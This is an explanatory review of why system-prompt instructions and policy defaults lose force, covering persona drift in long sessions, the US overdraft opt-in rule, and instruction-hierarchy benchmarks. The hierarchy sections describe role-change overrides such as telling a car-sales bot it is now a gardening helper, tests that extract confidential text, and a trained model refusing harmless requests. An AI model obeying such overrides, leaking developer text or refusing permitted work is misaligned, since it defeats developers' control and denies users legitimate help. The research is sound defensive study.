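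Coding tools periodically replace the older part of a session with a summary to save space, a step called compaction. Compaction did not reliably reset the model. Over 169 compactions, the average gap changed by only −0.03 points, and in the main session the drift grew after a compaction about as often as it shrank.

Removing the old history will not help for long if, as the results suggest, almost any stretch of coding work can produce the drift within a few dozen steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no gap after five steps but a gap of 0.68 after 25, and Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.68 after one. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Shuffled text from the same session and text from an unrelated session had nearly the same effect as the original.

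### Conversations that settle into a pattern

Drift that starts early and then levels off also appears when models talk to each other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with system prompts instructing one model to support a proposition and the other to oppose it. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then tracked how those numbers changed over the debate.

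When two copies of the same model debated, their replies began much like those of other models but moved towards a region characteristic of that model. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, increasingly commented on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 remained combative. The models also separated in this way when neither side had a position to defend, and repeated runs ended in similar regions.

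The separation score is weaker evidence than it looks. Values above 1 are supposed to show that a model's endpoints are distinct, but the formula counts the spread within both groups as part of the distance between them, so the score is above 1 even when two models' endpoints overlap completely. The neutral debates and repeated runs are better evidence for the pattern.

The system prompts held better in some models than in others. Ko and Geiping had each model fill in a questionnaire about its position after every turn. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral whichever side they were assigned, and some GPT models told to oppose a proposition became more supportive of it. Grok kept a strong position throughout. A model's final position also depended on its partner. When different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each model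 had debated a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, and Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way.

### Two hundred turns without a lost fact

*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) appears to contradict all this. Ma and Liu gave models 12 facts or rules at the start of a conversation, such as a project's codename. Every later message included 400 to 800 words of distracting text, some of it false. The model then had to summarise the session or answer a question that depended on the original facts. GPT-4o still had all 12 right when the researchers stopped at turn 142, and a DeepSeek model had all 12 right at turn 200. When the researchers tried to change the codename in a later message, GPT-4o pointed out the original instruction and asked for clarification.

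As Ma and Liu acknowledge, the test mostly measured recall. Every turn asked for the information the model had to keep. Zhu and Yuan's models were also good at stating their instructions, but usually failed when they had to apply a rule while answering a question about something else. In the headphone example, the user's request was about products and didn't mention the price limit.

GPT-4o also often repeated the facts word for word in its summaries. Each summary became part of the context, so the next turn had a copy of the facts a few hundred words back. These copies were in effect reminders, which a model does not normally produce when it plays a character or writes in a certain format.

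Whether an instruction holds also depends on what it asks for. A codename is either right or wrong, and nothing in a model's training favours a different one, but a persona with visible symptoms conflicts with the fluent, attentive manner that companies train into their chatbots. Some instructions fail from the start. In a separate single-question test, Ma and Liu asked GPT-4o for a 1,000-word essay and got 326 words. If they had first checked the length at turn 50 of a conversation, they might have mistaken this failure for fading.

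The experiments also used different models, but that is unlikely to be the main reason their results differ. GPT-4o is older than every model Leins and colleagues tested, and those newer models lost their persona within 28 turns.

### What weakens a prompt

Researchers have suggested three main explanations for drift. The first is diluted attention, in which the prompt becomes a smaller part of the context as the conversation grows. The second is accumulating contrary text, in which the conversation fills up with examples of other behaviour and the model imitates them. The third is a return to the trained persona, the manner a model has when no prompt specifies another. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, a paper from October 2026, distinguishes three similar problems: useful text surrounded by irrelevant history, interference from earlier errors or distractions,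 and standing instructions that lose influence.

These explanations partly overlap. Dilution explains why a prompt loses influence but not what replaces it. With no other influence, a model would presumably fall back on its trained persona. If contrary text is the cause, behaviour should instead move towards whatever the conversation contains. The fading ADHD student fits both explanations.

Some of the evidence clearly favours contrary text as the explanation. Llama 2 picked up its partner's instruction, and the models in ContextEcho moved away from their trained manner rather than back towards it. Dilution also can't explain the gap between real sessions and filler, since both were equally long. But the filler may have had a sizeable effect too. In one comparison, scores after real sessions were 0.20 points lower than after filler and 0.68 lower than with no earlier text, which suggests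 that a long context lowers the score even when it is meaningless.

*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) found that changing how messages are labelled can help models keep to their roles, even when the wording of the messages stays the same. In conversations between two models, the study replaced the standard role labels in each model's copy of the history with labels that marked every message as its own or its partner's. With the standard labels, human reviewers found that between 9% and 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models, had a message in which one model took on the other's role. They found none with the new labels. Persona drift also decreased on most measures, but did not disappear. Relabelling barely changes the length of the history, so dilution cannot explain the improvement. Some of the drift in experiments where models talk to each other may therefore come from confusion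 over who is who, which an ordinary chat with a person might not cause.

Zhu and Yuan's recall test rules out the simplest version of dilution, in which the model can no longer find the instruction. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which the model attends too little to the instruction when asked about something else, such as headphones, because asking a model for its instructions directs its attention to them.

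Two changes to the same conversation would help separate the explanations. A researcher could keep the system prompt but replace the chat with neutral filler of equal length. If the prompt's effect weakened just as much, dilution would be the likely cause. The researcher could also keep the chat but rewrite the model's earlier replies so that they all obeyed the prompt. If later replies then obeyed it too, the accumulated text was the cause. To test for a return to the trained persona, the researcher could run the same prompt with several very different conversation partners. The model would be returning to that persona if it ended up with the same manner every time, and imitating if it came to resemble each partner.

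### Restating the instruction

The most obvious remedy is to repeat the instruction. Leins and colleagues compared several ways to do this in 1,200 conversations, including the 200 without reminders. Some models received the full persona again, and others received a two-sentence reminder to stay in character. The reminders came either on a fixed schedule or whenever the judges' scores moved too far from the first rating. In another condition, a separate model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a specific correction. Each reminder stayed in the context only for the next reply.

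| What the model received | Usual number of times | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 3 | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 5 | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 3 | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 4 | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
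| Specific correction, after drift | 3 | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift before giving a reminder worked no better overall than giving reminders on a fixed schedule, even though it usually led to more of them. With the fixed schedule, scores held roughly steady across intervals that included a reminder and fell by about five points across intervals without one.

The specific corrections worked far better, but the model writing them had access to the 18 symptoms that the judges were scoring and the target for each. The corrections could therefore address exactly what the test measured, so the 87% may not carry over to qualities that nobody is measuring.

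Another approach is to store standing instructions in a dedicated section at the start of the context, apart from the rest of the history. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* describes a system that does this and reports that models followed the instructions better over long conversations.

### A 78-token anchor

Ding and colleagues tried an exchange of about 78 tokens, which they call an anchor. It has two user messages, each with a scripted reply. One message reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences. The other asks for a bare terminal command to demonstrate a format.

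On Claude Sonnet 5, the anchor raised the average score for assistant-like answers from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. Placebo exchanges with the same structure but unrelated content, such as unit conversions, raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16. So part of the benefit came from having any brief, orderly exchange, and the rest came from the anchor's content. Giving the same instructions twice without a demonstration did just as well, at 2.99. The effect on these questions was still strong 100 messages later.

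The anchor is better described as a new instruction that the model followed than as a repair of the original persona. The anchor states that the model has no preferences, and the judge then gives higher scores when the model denies having any. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 3.00 with the anchor and 1.47 after meaningless filler, so the anchor produced a stronger assistant manner than the model showed without the coding session.

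The anchor helped about as much as a placebo on format rules that it did not demonstrate. Ding and colleagues tested four such rules, including a table with an exact header, in 20 sessions. Sonnet 5 passed 82.1% of the time without help, 90.2% with the anchor and 89.4% with a placebo about unit conversions. Much of the gain was gone after 100 more messages. In most failures without the anchor, the model made the minor mistake of putting code formatting around an otherwise correct answer.

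Four older Anthropic models gave answers that were 0.15 to 0.43 points more assistant-like when an identity reminder was in recent user messages than when the same reminder was in the system prompt. This happened even though a system prompt formally outranks a user message.

### When the old rule no longer applies

Zhu and Yuan tested a procedure that restated a rule at every turn, checked each reply and made the model try again if the reply failed. At turn 12, this raised Gemini-3.1-Pro's pass rate from 54% to 78.4%, compared with 65.6% after a single reminder. Restating the rule produced most of the improvement and used about 13% more tokens. However, repeating a rule can also make it too hard to change.

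They then ran 35 conversations in which the user had cancelled or changed the rule. Without the procedure, the models wrongly followed the old rule once. When the procedure kept restating the old rule, they followed it 26 times. When it restated the updated rule instead, they never followed the old one. A developer who automatically repeats a default without checking whether the user has changed it can accidentally make it close to a hard constraint.

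## The bank overdraft rule and other defaults people leave

Hardly anyone was trying to undo the default in the pension plans or the long conversations, but American banks had a strong reason to undo the one that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, imposed on them in 2010. With overdraft cover, a bank lets a payment go through even though the account is short of money, then charges a fee. The new rule let banks charge these fees on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card payments only if the customer had signed up for the cover. If the customer did nothing, the bank would refuse the payment. In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), the law professor Lauren Willis compares this rule with automatic enrolment to explain why some defaults hold and others do not.

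### A default modelled on pensions

The Federal Reserve cited research on automatic enrolment as evidence that people tend to keep defaults. It wanted fewer overdrafts, especially among people who overdrew repeatedly, because the cover was a very expensive way to borrow. The average fee was about $27, and a typical debit card overdraft was $20. For someone who repaid after a week, that is equivalent to an annual interest rate of

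(27 / 20) × (365 / 7) × 100 ≈ 7,039%.

Many banks also offered cheaper arrangements, such as an automatic transfer from a savings account for about $5.

The rule left out cheques and regular payments. Customers generally wanted the bank to pay these because they were often for rent or a mortgage, and a bounced cheque usually led to a further charge from the payee. A refused card payment cost nothing. Regulators did not impose a ban because a few people might occasionally need the cover for an important purchase.

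They also expected banks to resist. Customers therefore had to sign up by a definite act, such as ticking a box, after receiving a separate notice about overdraft coverage and its fees. Banks had to offer the same account terms to people who did not sign up.

### How banks moved their customers

Americans paid an estimated $20 billion in fees on card and cash machine overdrafts in 2009, and a small group probably paid most of it. At banks that a federal regulator studied in 2006, the 14% of customers who overdrew at least five times a year paid more than 90% of the fees. These customers were disproportionately poor or from ethnic minorities. Banks could keep most of the revenue by persuading a small share of their customers to leave the default, and consultants advised them to concentrate on the people who overdrew most often.

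The banks' methods worked against all the usual reasons for keeping a default. Signing up took little effort, since a customer could press a button on a cash machine or say yes to an employee standing next to it. New customers had to tick one of two boxes when they opened an account, so keeping the default took as much effort as leaving it. Refusing could take more effort in the long run, because the offers kept coming. In one survey, almost half of the people who had signed up did so at least partly to stop the marketing.

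Customers' attachment to the status quo ended up favouring the banks. The Federal Reserve let banks collect consent before the rule took effect, while customers still had overdraft cover, so banks could present doing nothing as a loss. One advertisement read "Don't lose your ATM & Debit Card Overdraft Protection". The official model form did not show which option was the default, so customers could hardly take the default as an endorsement. Some banks recommended the service themselves, telling customers that most people preferred to have it.

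Many customers misunderstood the offer. Nearly two-thirds of those who had signed up said they wanted to avoid bouncing paper cheques, which the rule did not affect. Sixty per cent wanted to avoid a fee for refused card payments, although no such fee existed. Both figures come from consumer groups that were campaigning for limits on overdraft fees, so they deserve some caution. But the Pew Center on the States also found confusion in a 2012 survey, in which more than half of the people who had paid one of these fees in the previous year did not believe they had signed up.

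### Who signed up

In late 2010, a few months after the rule took effect, the customers who overdrew most often were the most likely to leave the default.

| Customers | Share who had signed up |
|---|---|
| One large bank, 10 or more overdrafts a year | 53% |
| Same bank, 4 to 9 overdrafts a year | 41% |
| Same bank, fewer than 4 overdrafts a year | 21% |
| Several large banks, more than 10 overdrafts in six months | 45% |
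| Same banks, 4 to 10 overdrafts in six months | 35% |
| Same banks, all accounts | 15% |

At the large banks with the highest sign-up rates, 66% of the heaviest overdraft users had signed up for overdraft cover. By 2012, some large banks were signing up more than half of their new customers. Community banks that offered the cover reported a sign-up rate of 60% across all accounts.

Roughly three-quarters of customers never overdrew, so the default made no practical difference to them. The 15% in the last row is therefore misleading on its own, since it makes this default look about as firm as automatic enrolment.

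Willis concludes that the rule failed dramatically among frequent overdrafters. The early figures suggest a less severe failure, since more than half of the heaviest users at several large banks had not signed up by the end of 2010. By one estimate, overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%, but that revenue includes fees on cheques, which the rule did not cover. The average fee also rose to between $30 and $35, so the number of overdrafts probably fell by more than revenue did.

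### Four conditions for a slippery default

Willis argues that a default set by policymakers will not stick when four conditions come together.

| Condition | Overdraft cover | Workplace pensions |
|---|---|---|
| A motivated opponent | Yes, banks earn the fees | No, plan providers and employers generally gain when more staff save |
| Access to the person | Yes, through branches, cash machines and online banking | Employers and providers have access, but use it to encourage saving |
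| A confusing decision | Yes, many banks offer at least four arrangements with different fees | Yes, many employees misunderstand their plans |
| Uncertain preferences | Yes, few people expect to overdraw | Yes, people want to save but are unsure how much |

The only clear difference between the two cases is the motivated opponent. Employers that match contributions do pay more when more staff join, but those in the early studies had chosen automatic enrolment themselves. Confusion and uncertain preferences usually make defaults stronger, because people who don't know what they want tend to accept whatever guidance is available. But they can equally follow a salesperson's advice to leave the default.

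Pensions and overdrafts differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot prove that the opponent is what matters. Credit cards are a closer comparison. A 2009 law created a very similar default for the fees card companies charged customers for exceeding their credit limit. Restrictions introduced alongside it capped these fees, in practice, at $35 a month. Most card companies then decided that the remaining revenue was not worth a campaign to get customers to leave the default.

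An opponent of a default can sometimes reach people without having any formal role in their decision. When Sweden introduced individual pension accounts with a low-cost default fund, the government ran the selection process. Investment companies advertised heavily, and those with the most expensive funds were very successful at attracting people. But the government had also encouraged people to choose for themselves, so advertising was not the only pressure to leave the default.

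Defaults can also have opponents other than companies, such as the police. In the United States, silence is the default for people under arrest, yet Willis notes that almost all of them talk.

### Tax refunds and savings bonds

People with clear preferences are harder to sway, whether by a sales pitch or by a default. In *When a Nudge Isn't Enough* (2013), Bronchetti, Dee and colleagues found this with a savings default, which they tested at eight sites near Philadelphia where volunteers prepared tax returns for people on low incomes. The 259 participants had an average income of just under $18,000 and were due an average refund of about $1,900.

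Near the end of each appointment, the volunteer gave the client one of two worksheets, alternating from one client to the next. On one, clients could write in how much of their refund, if any, they wanted to put into US savings bonds. The other had a circled amount, about 10% of the refund, which would go into bonds unless the client chose a different amount, including zero. The researchers told the volunteers not to give advice or make a sales pitch.

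About 9% of people bought bonds, whichever worksheet they received. The estimated effect of the default was close to zero, and the data ruled out an increase of more than about eight percentage points. In Madrian and Shea's pension study, automatic enrolment raised participation by about 50 percentage points.

The most likely explanation is that people already had plans for the money. Three-quarters expected to spend their refund, and nearly 70% were having trouble paying bills. Paying off expensive credit card debt could easily be a better use of the refund than buying a bond. People can also leave pension defaults. Bronchetti and colleagues cite a British firm where only about a quarter of employees stayed at the default contribution of 12% of pay.

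Other explanations are possible. About half of the volunteers, weighted by how many clients they served, thought limited knowledge of bonds was an important reason people didn't buy them. Participants also had to decide during the appointment, so procrastination could not keep them in the default, as it can with a pension. The experiment also found no effect among people without bill trouble, but that group had only 64 people, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

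### Leaving by preference and leaving under pressure

In *Nudges that fail* (2017), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives two main reasons why defaults fall short, which the tax filers and the bank customers illustrate. People may already have strong preferences, or someone may use a "counternudge" to persuade them to choose differently. Sunstein also lists lesser causes, including confusion, effects that fade, and compensating behaviour that cancels out the benefit.

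If people leave a default because of a preference they already had, the default was probably wrong for them, and policymakers can reasonably do nothing. If an opponent of the default got them to leave, their departure is much weaker evidence of what they wanted. Policymakers may then want to improve the default or counter the opponent's persuasion, and they can also use incentives, mandates or bans.

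The overdraft case probably contains both kinds of departure. In the Pew survey, more than 75% of people who had overdrawn in the previous year said they would rather have a card payment refused than pay a $35 fee. Over half of those who had overdrawn more than ten times said the same, but a sizeable minority did not, and they may have wanted the cover. Willis also accepts that someone can sign up for a bad reason and still be better off.

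Staying with a default does not prove that it suits the person either. In *Nudges that should fail?*, Tor (2019) points out that some nudges succeed when they should fail. The 5% pension default that apparently held down some employees' saving may be an example.

### More time to decide

Defaults may also lose influence when people spend longer on a decision. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, and a meta-analysis that added four pilot experiments. Preselecting the desired option made people more likely to choose it when they decided quickly, but had little or no effect when they took longer.

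This happened both when people set their own pace and when the experimenters controlled the time, so the result is not due only to differences between people who decide quickly and people who decide slowly. It also appeared when participants did not know their time was limited.

Employees have years to change a pension default, and many still keep it. This fits the experiments, because an employee who never opens the letter spends no time deciding. The tax refund result is harder to reconcile with them, since people had to choose during an appointment and the default still had no effect. Perhaps their plans for the money were so definite that the default would have made no difference however long they had to decide.

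### Whether these defaults need a law behind them

Willis concludes that if firms have the motive and means to undo a default, it needs the support of substantive regulation, meaning direct limits on what they can sell or charge. Stricter rules about leaving the default might help, such as banning forms that force a choice, limiting banks to asking each customer once, or requiring a waiting period before overdraft coverage begins.

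However, banks would look for ways around such rules, and the constitutional protection of commercial speech limits how far American regulators can control marketing. Making the default harder to leave would also hurt people who need overdraft coverage. If regulators made leaving hard enough to overcome the banks' efforts, the default would start to resemble a hard constraint. Willis thinks direct regulation would then be more transparent, and probably more effective and cheaper.

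People are supposed to be able to leave a default. Regulators chose a default instead of a ban because they thought some customers would benefit from overdraft cover, so a high sign-up rate is not in itself a failure. This argument is convincing for the tax refunds, where nobody was pushing people to refuse the bonds, but less convincing for overdrafts, because so many of the people paying the fees did not think they had signed up.

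A regulator could test the reply by cancelling a customer's overdraft cover after the first fee and letting the customer sign up again. Customers who wanted the cover would presumably sign up, even if the bank could not call them first.

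## System prompts against a contrary request or a trained habit

A chatbot's user can challenge a developer's default by typing one sentence, whereas American banks needed a marketing campaign to get customers out of the overdraft default. Once the user does so, the developer's default holds reliably only if the model has been trained to rank the developer's instruction above the user's.

Training can also lead a model to break the developer's instructions, even when nobody in the conversation asks it to. For example, a model trained on many statements that Paris is the capital of France will tend to write "Paris" even if the system prompt forbids the word.

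### The instruction hierarchy

An instruction hierarchy ranks instructions by their source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI proposed one and a way to train models to follow it. They argued that models often gave a developer's system prompt no more priority than text from a user or a web page, like a computer that runs every program with administrator privileges. Their ranking puts system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own output, then the results of tools such as web search.

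The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars and a user asks it to speak Spanish, the model should sell cars in Spanish. If the user instead tells it that it is now a gardening helper, it should keep selling cars.

Wallace and colleagues wrote different training examples for compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a complete request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines". They spread the pieces over the system and user messages, then trained the model to give the same answer as it would to the complete request. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one, or to refuse if ignoring it left no sensible way to reply.

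After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed higher-ranking instructions much more often, even in kinds of conflict the training had not covered. It also refused some harmless requests. A model can put developers' instructions first by ignoring users entirely, so the training must also teach it which user requests to follow. Much of this work aims to stop people from misusing an application by deliberately writing conflicting instructions, but harmless conflicts also test whether a model follows the ranking.

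*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) reviews later research. Some groups have changed how a model represents the source of each piece of text, so that it relies less on markers in the context. Others have trained models to ignore instructions inside data, or built a collection of conflicts for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. There are also many new tests, some with far more ranks than the original four.

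### When the user is entitled to win

An override is acceptable if the developer left the matter open and a failure otherwise. The car dealer's prompt doesn't specify a language, so a reply in Spanish is fine. If the prompt had included "Only respond in English", the same reply would be a failure.

Developers can remove the doubt by writing the exception into the prompt, as Anthropic did for Claude's formatting. Otherwise, it can be unclear whether an exception is allowed. Wallace and colleagues say the car-selling chatbot should not answer a question about the Navier-Stokes equation, which describes how fluids move. Some dealers would agree, but others might not mind if it answered briefly.

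An instruction such as "Answer with at least 300 words" could also be either a requirement or just the length the developer expects most people to want. Under the hierarchy, it overrides a user's request for fewer than 50 words. Tests of the hierarchy therefore generally score a short answer as a failure, although some developers would be happy with it.

### English or French

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the hierarchy with conflicts whose outcome a program could check. One of its 100 tasks was to write a blog post about a trip to Japan. In one version, the system prompt required the entire response in English while the user asked for it entirely in French, and another version swapped the languages. The paper did the same for capital letters, word count, number of sentences, and the presence and frequency of certain keywords, which gave 1,200 combinations.

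Swapping the languages distinguishes obedience from a preference for one language. If the developer always wanted English, a model that writes in English no matter what anyone asks would score 100% without considering rank. Swapping the languages in half the tests lowers its score to 50%.

A score of 50% could also come from a model that chooses a language at random, so Geng and colleagues used two further measures. The priority adherence ratio is

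D / (D + U),

where D is the share of replies that satisfy only the developer's instruction and U is the share that satisfy only the user's. For the language conflict, constraint bias is

(E − F) / (E + F),

where E and F are the shares of replies entirely in English and entirely in French. Geng and colleagues measured this bias with both instructions in the user's message, so that neither outranked the other. The model that always writes in English has a priority adherence of 0.5 and a bias of 1. The model that chooses at random also has a priority adherence of 0.5, but its bias is 0. A model that always follows the user has a priority adherence of 0.

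All six models came out in 2024. The table shows how often they followed an instruction on its own, and how often they followed only the developer's instruction when instructions conflicted. For the last column, the system prompt also included the words "You must always follow this constraint".

| Model | Single instruction | Conflict | Conflict, with emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |
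| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |

The models could follow these instructions, so most of the failures came from the conflict. A model that didn't follow the system prompt didn't always follow the user either, because a reply that mixed English and French counted as satisfying neither. Qwen, however, always followed the user in the language conflict.

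The models often had strong preferences. When given no ranking, all six favoured lower case over capitals and longer texts over ones with fewer than five sentences. Other preferences varied by model. Qwen tended to write short answers, and the smaller Llama model long ones. A developer whose instruction happened to match the model's preference could easily have believed that the system prompt determined the output.

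GPT-4o pointed out the conflict in 12% of its replies. Fewer than 1% of those replies followed the user's instruction alone, but about half followed neither instruction. Geng and colleagues attribute this pattern to OpenAI's hierarchy training. This is plausible because the two OpenAI models also had the highest scores, but models from different companies differ in many other ways.

### Newer models

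McCauley and colleagues at the AI security company HiddenLayer published a broader test in July 2026, with 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user. The conflicts cover wording, topics, accuracy, confidential information and tool use. In one, the system prompt forbids the word "example" and the user asks the model to say it.

They ran 32 model configurations five times each. The "plain rule" and "firmer rule" columns below show results for the same 99 conflicts under different system prompts. The firmer version adds clauses that close loopholes and tell the model to ignore attempts to override the rule.

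| Model | All conflicts | Plain rule | Firmer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B (reasoning) | 95.6% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 92.7% | 96.4% | 96.1% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 80.1% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 80.1% | 93.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 73.8% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (no reasoning) | 71.7% | 57.1% | 82.5% |
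| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 70.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 33.1% | 70.6% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 56.4% | 46.4% | 68.5% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 78.3% | 93.2% |

Better models explain at most part of the difference between these figures and those from 2025. This test is evidently much easier than Geng and colleagues' basic test, since GPT-4o scored 85.7% here but only 47.0% there. Even on rules about language, wording and format, the closest match to the earlier conflicts, it scored 79.9%. The rise from GPT-4o to GPT 5.4 within the same test is better evidence of progress.

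Firmer wording raised the average by 15 percentage points. Some models may be poor at ranking instructions and need the firmer wording to follow the rule. Others may have treated the plain rule as a default that the user could change, which the firmer wording ruled out. The scores don't show which explanation applies, but in either case developers who want a rule to hold should say so explicitly.

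An even stricter version also required a scripted refusal. The average fell to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%. Models that kept the original rule but did not give the scripted refusal also failed, so the lower scores do not show that models broke that rule more often.

Indirect requests were slightly harder. A user might ask what "e.g." means and request a couple of examples, rather than ask for the word "example" itself. Average compliance was 83.1% for indirect requests and 85.8% for direct ones. The reasoning version of Grok 4.20 fell from 96.3% on direct requests to 86.3% on indirect ones, perhaps because an ordinary question gave it no sign of a conflict.

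The models followed a rule against using any tools only 53.2% of the time, the lowest rate for any rule, compared with 89.5% for a rule against one named tool. Developers train many of these models to use tools whenever tools would help, so a complete ban may conflict with a trained habit as well as with the user's request.

### Three places where a reasoning model can fail

A wrong answer does not show why the developer's instruction lost. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, looked for the cause in the reasoning that some models write before they answer. They distinguish three failures, which a conflict between English and French can illustrate:

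- **Identification:** the model overlooks the instruction to use English.
- **Resolution:** the model notices both instructions but decides that the user's should prevail.
- **Realisation:** the model correctly decides to answer in English, then answers in French.

Kariyappa and Suh of NVIDIA tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 541 conflicts between a system prompt and a later request, over matters such as capital letters, bullet points and word counts. They put zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two. An AI judge then read the reasoning behind each failure and identified the first step that went wrong.

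Failures generally became more common as the conversation got longer. Qwen mostly failed at resolution when there were no exchanges in between, but mainly at identification in longer conversations. Gemma failed less often overall, but its failures also shifted towards identification. On separate conflicts about confidential text, Claude mostly failed at realisation, whereas Qwen mostly failed at resolution.

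These categories depend on how well the written reasoning reflects what the model did. Kariyappa and Suh treat this reasoning as evidence rather than a complete record, because a model can use an instruction without mentioning it.

In a simpler experiment, Gemma was less likely to follow its system prompt when a contrary request came later in the conversation. The system prompt contained general advice and the line "Only respond in English." After some unrelated conversation, the user politely asked Gemma once to rewrite its previous response in French. Gemma kept to English in 61.7% of cases when the request came after one exchange and in none when it came after eight. Prompts can also lose influence in long conversations without a conflicting request.

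Gemma could nevertheless detect the conflict almost every time when the researchers asked it to look for one. In a separate check of the user's message, it spotted 99.6% of the 541 conflicts with formatting and similar rules, compared with 99.4% for GPT-5.3 and 98.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Kariyappa and Suh used this ability in two remedies. One checks the conversation while the model is writing its answer, and restarts the answer with a warning if it finds a conflict. The other reviews the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if necessary. Reviewing the draft prevented 81% to 99% of the failures on these rules, depending on the model. It increased Gemma's median response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the parallel check.

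Such checks can also interfere with legitimate overrides. With Claude, the parallel check gave unnecessary warnings on 12.2% of requests compatible with the system prompt, and the draft review on 13.9%. For Gemma, the rates were 0.2% and zero. A false alarm does not necessarily make the answer worse, but Kariyappa and Suh measured the effect on answers only for Gemma, where it was negligible.

In the tests with confidential text, Claude often refused to reveal a phrase but quoted it in the refusal. Prohibitions generally carry this risk, because a developer who names a forbidden word also puts it in the model's context.

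### Prohibitions that backfire

Psychologists have known since the 1980s that telling people not to think of a white bear can make them think of one. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in nine open models. A typical prompt asked for text about farm animals and added "Do not mention sheep." The researchers then inserted up to 1,024 tokens of other text and measured the probability that the next word would be "sheep".

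They measured the change in bits, where an increase of one bit doubles the probability. Averaged over the different lengths of related text, the increase was 4.3 bits for BLOOM-560M, a factor of about 19, and 2.8 bits for Llama 3 8B Instruct, a factor of about seven. When the inserted text repeated the surrounding text, Llama's increase was only 0.3 bits. GPT-OSS-20B showed almost no increase with any kind of text.

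However, these increases are relative to the same prompt followed by the longest inserted text, not to a prompt without the ban. A word is often more likely shortly after someone has mentioned it, so "Write about sheep" might produce the same pattern. Mann and colleagues included prompts without the ban in their design but did not use them for these figures. Several of the models also had no training in following instructions. The results therefore give little reason to think the prohibition itself backfired.

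*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) makes the more useful comparison, although it tests only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rana collected 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___", and ran each with and without an instruction not to use that word. The probability of the expected word without the instruction, P0, measures the strength of the model's habit. Rana then sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the instruction included.

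| P0, probability without the ban | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 43.9% |

In a fitted curve, the log odds of the model breaking the ban are −2.95 + 2.76·P0, where P0 is the probability that it would have used the word without the ban. The predicted probability of breaking the ban rises from about 5% when P0 is 0 to about 45% when P0 is 1. Individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

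The ban failed most often on the prompts where it also lowered the word's probability the most. Among the 903 prompts with the strongest habit, the model would have used the word at least 80% of the time without a ban, and Rana's averages imply that the ban lowered that probability by about 56 percentage points. Among the 1,004 prompts with the weakest habit, where the word was already unlikely, the same calculation gives an average rise of just under one point.

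The ban did backfire on some prompts. It raised the probability of the forbidden word in about one prompt in six (27% of the 624 prompts where the model's top answer broke the ban, and 13% of the other 1,876). Some of these increases may be noise, because Rana counted any rise, however small, and repeated measurements of the same prompt differed slightly. But in the 62 failures where P0 was below 0.2, the average rise was 41 points. Large rises are expected in these cases, because the model could fail only if the word had become much more likely.

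Rana also tested where in the model the ban takes effect. Just before the model answered, Rana replaced the activations at one layer with those from a run without the ban. Replacing them in the first 18 of the 28 layers made no difference. Replacing them in the last two layers raised the probability of the forbidden word by 24 to 38 points in prompts where the ban had worked. Where the ban had failed, the same replacement lowered the probability by 11 to 14 points, so the ban had been pushing the model towards the word.

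The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes, so this difference in attention does not explain the failures. Rana recommends describing what to avoid without naming it, for instance by ruling out all cities instead of "Paris". This might prevent the cases where naming the word makes the model more likely to use it, but Rana did not test it.

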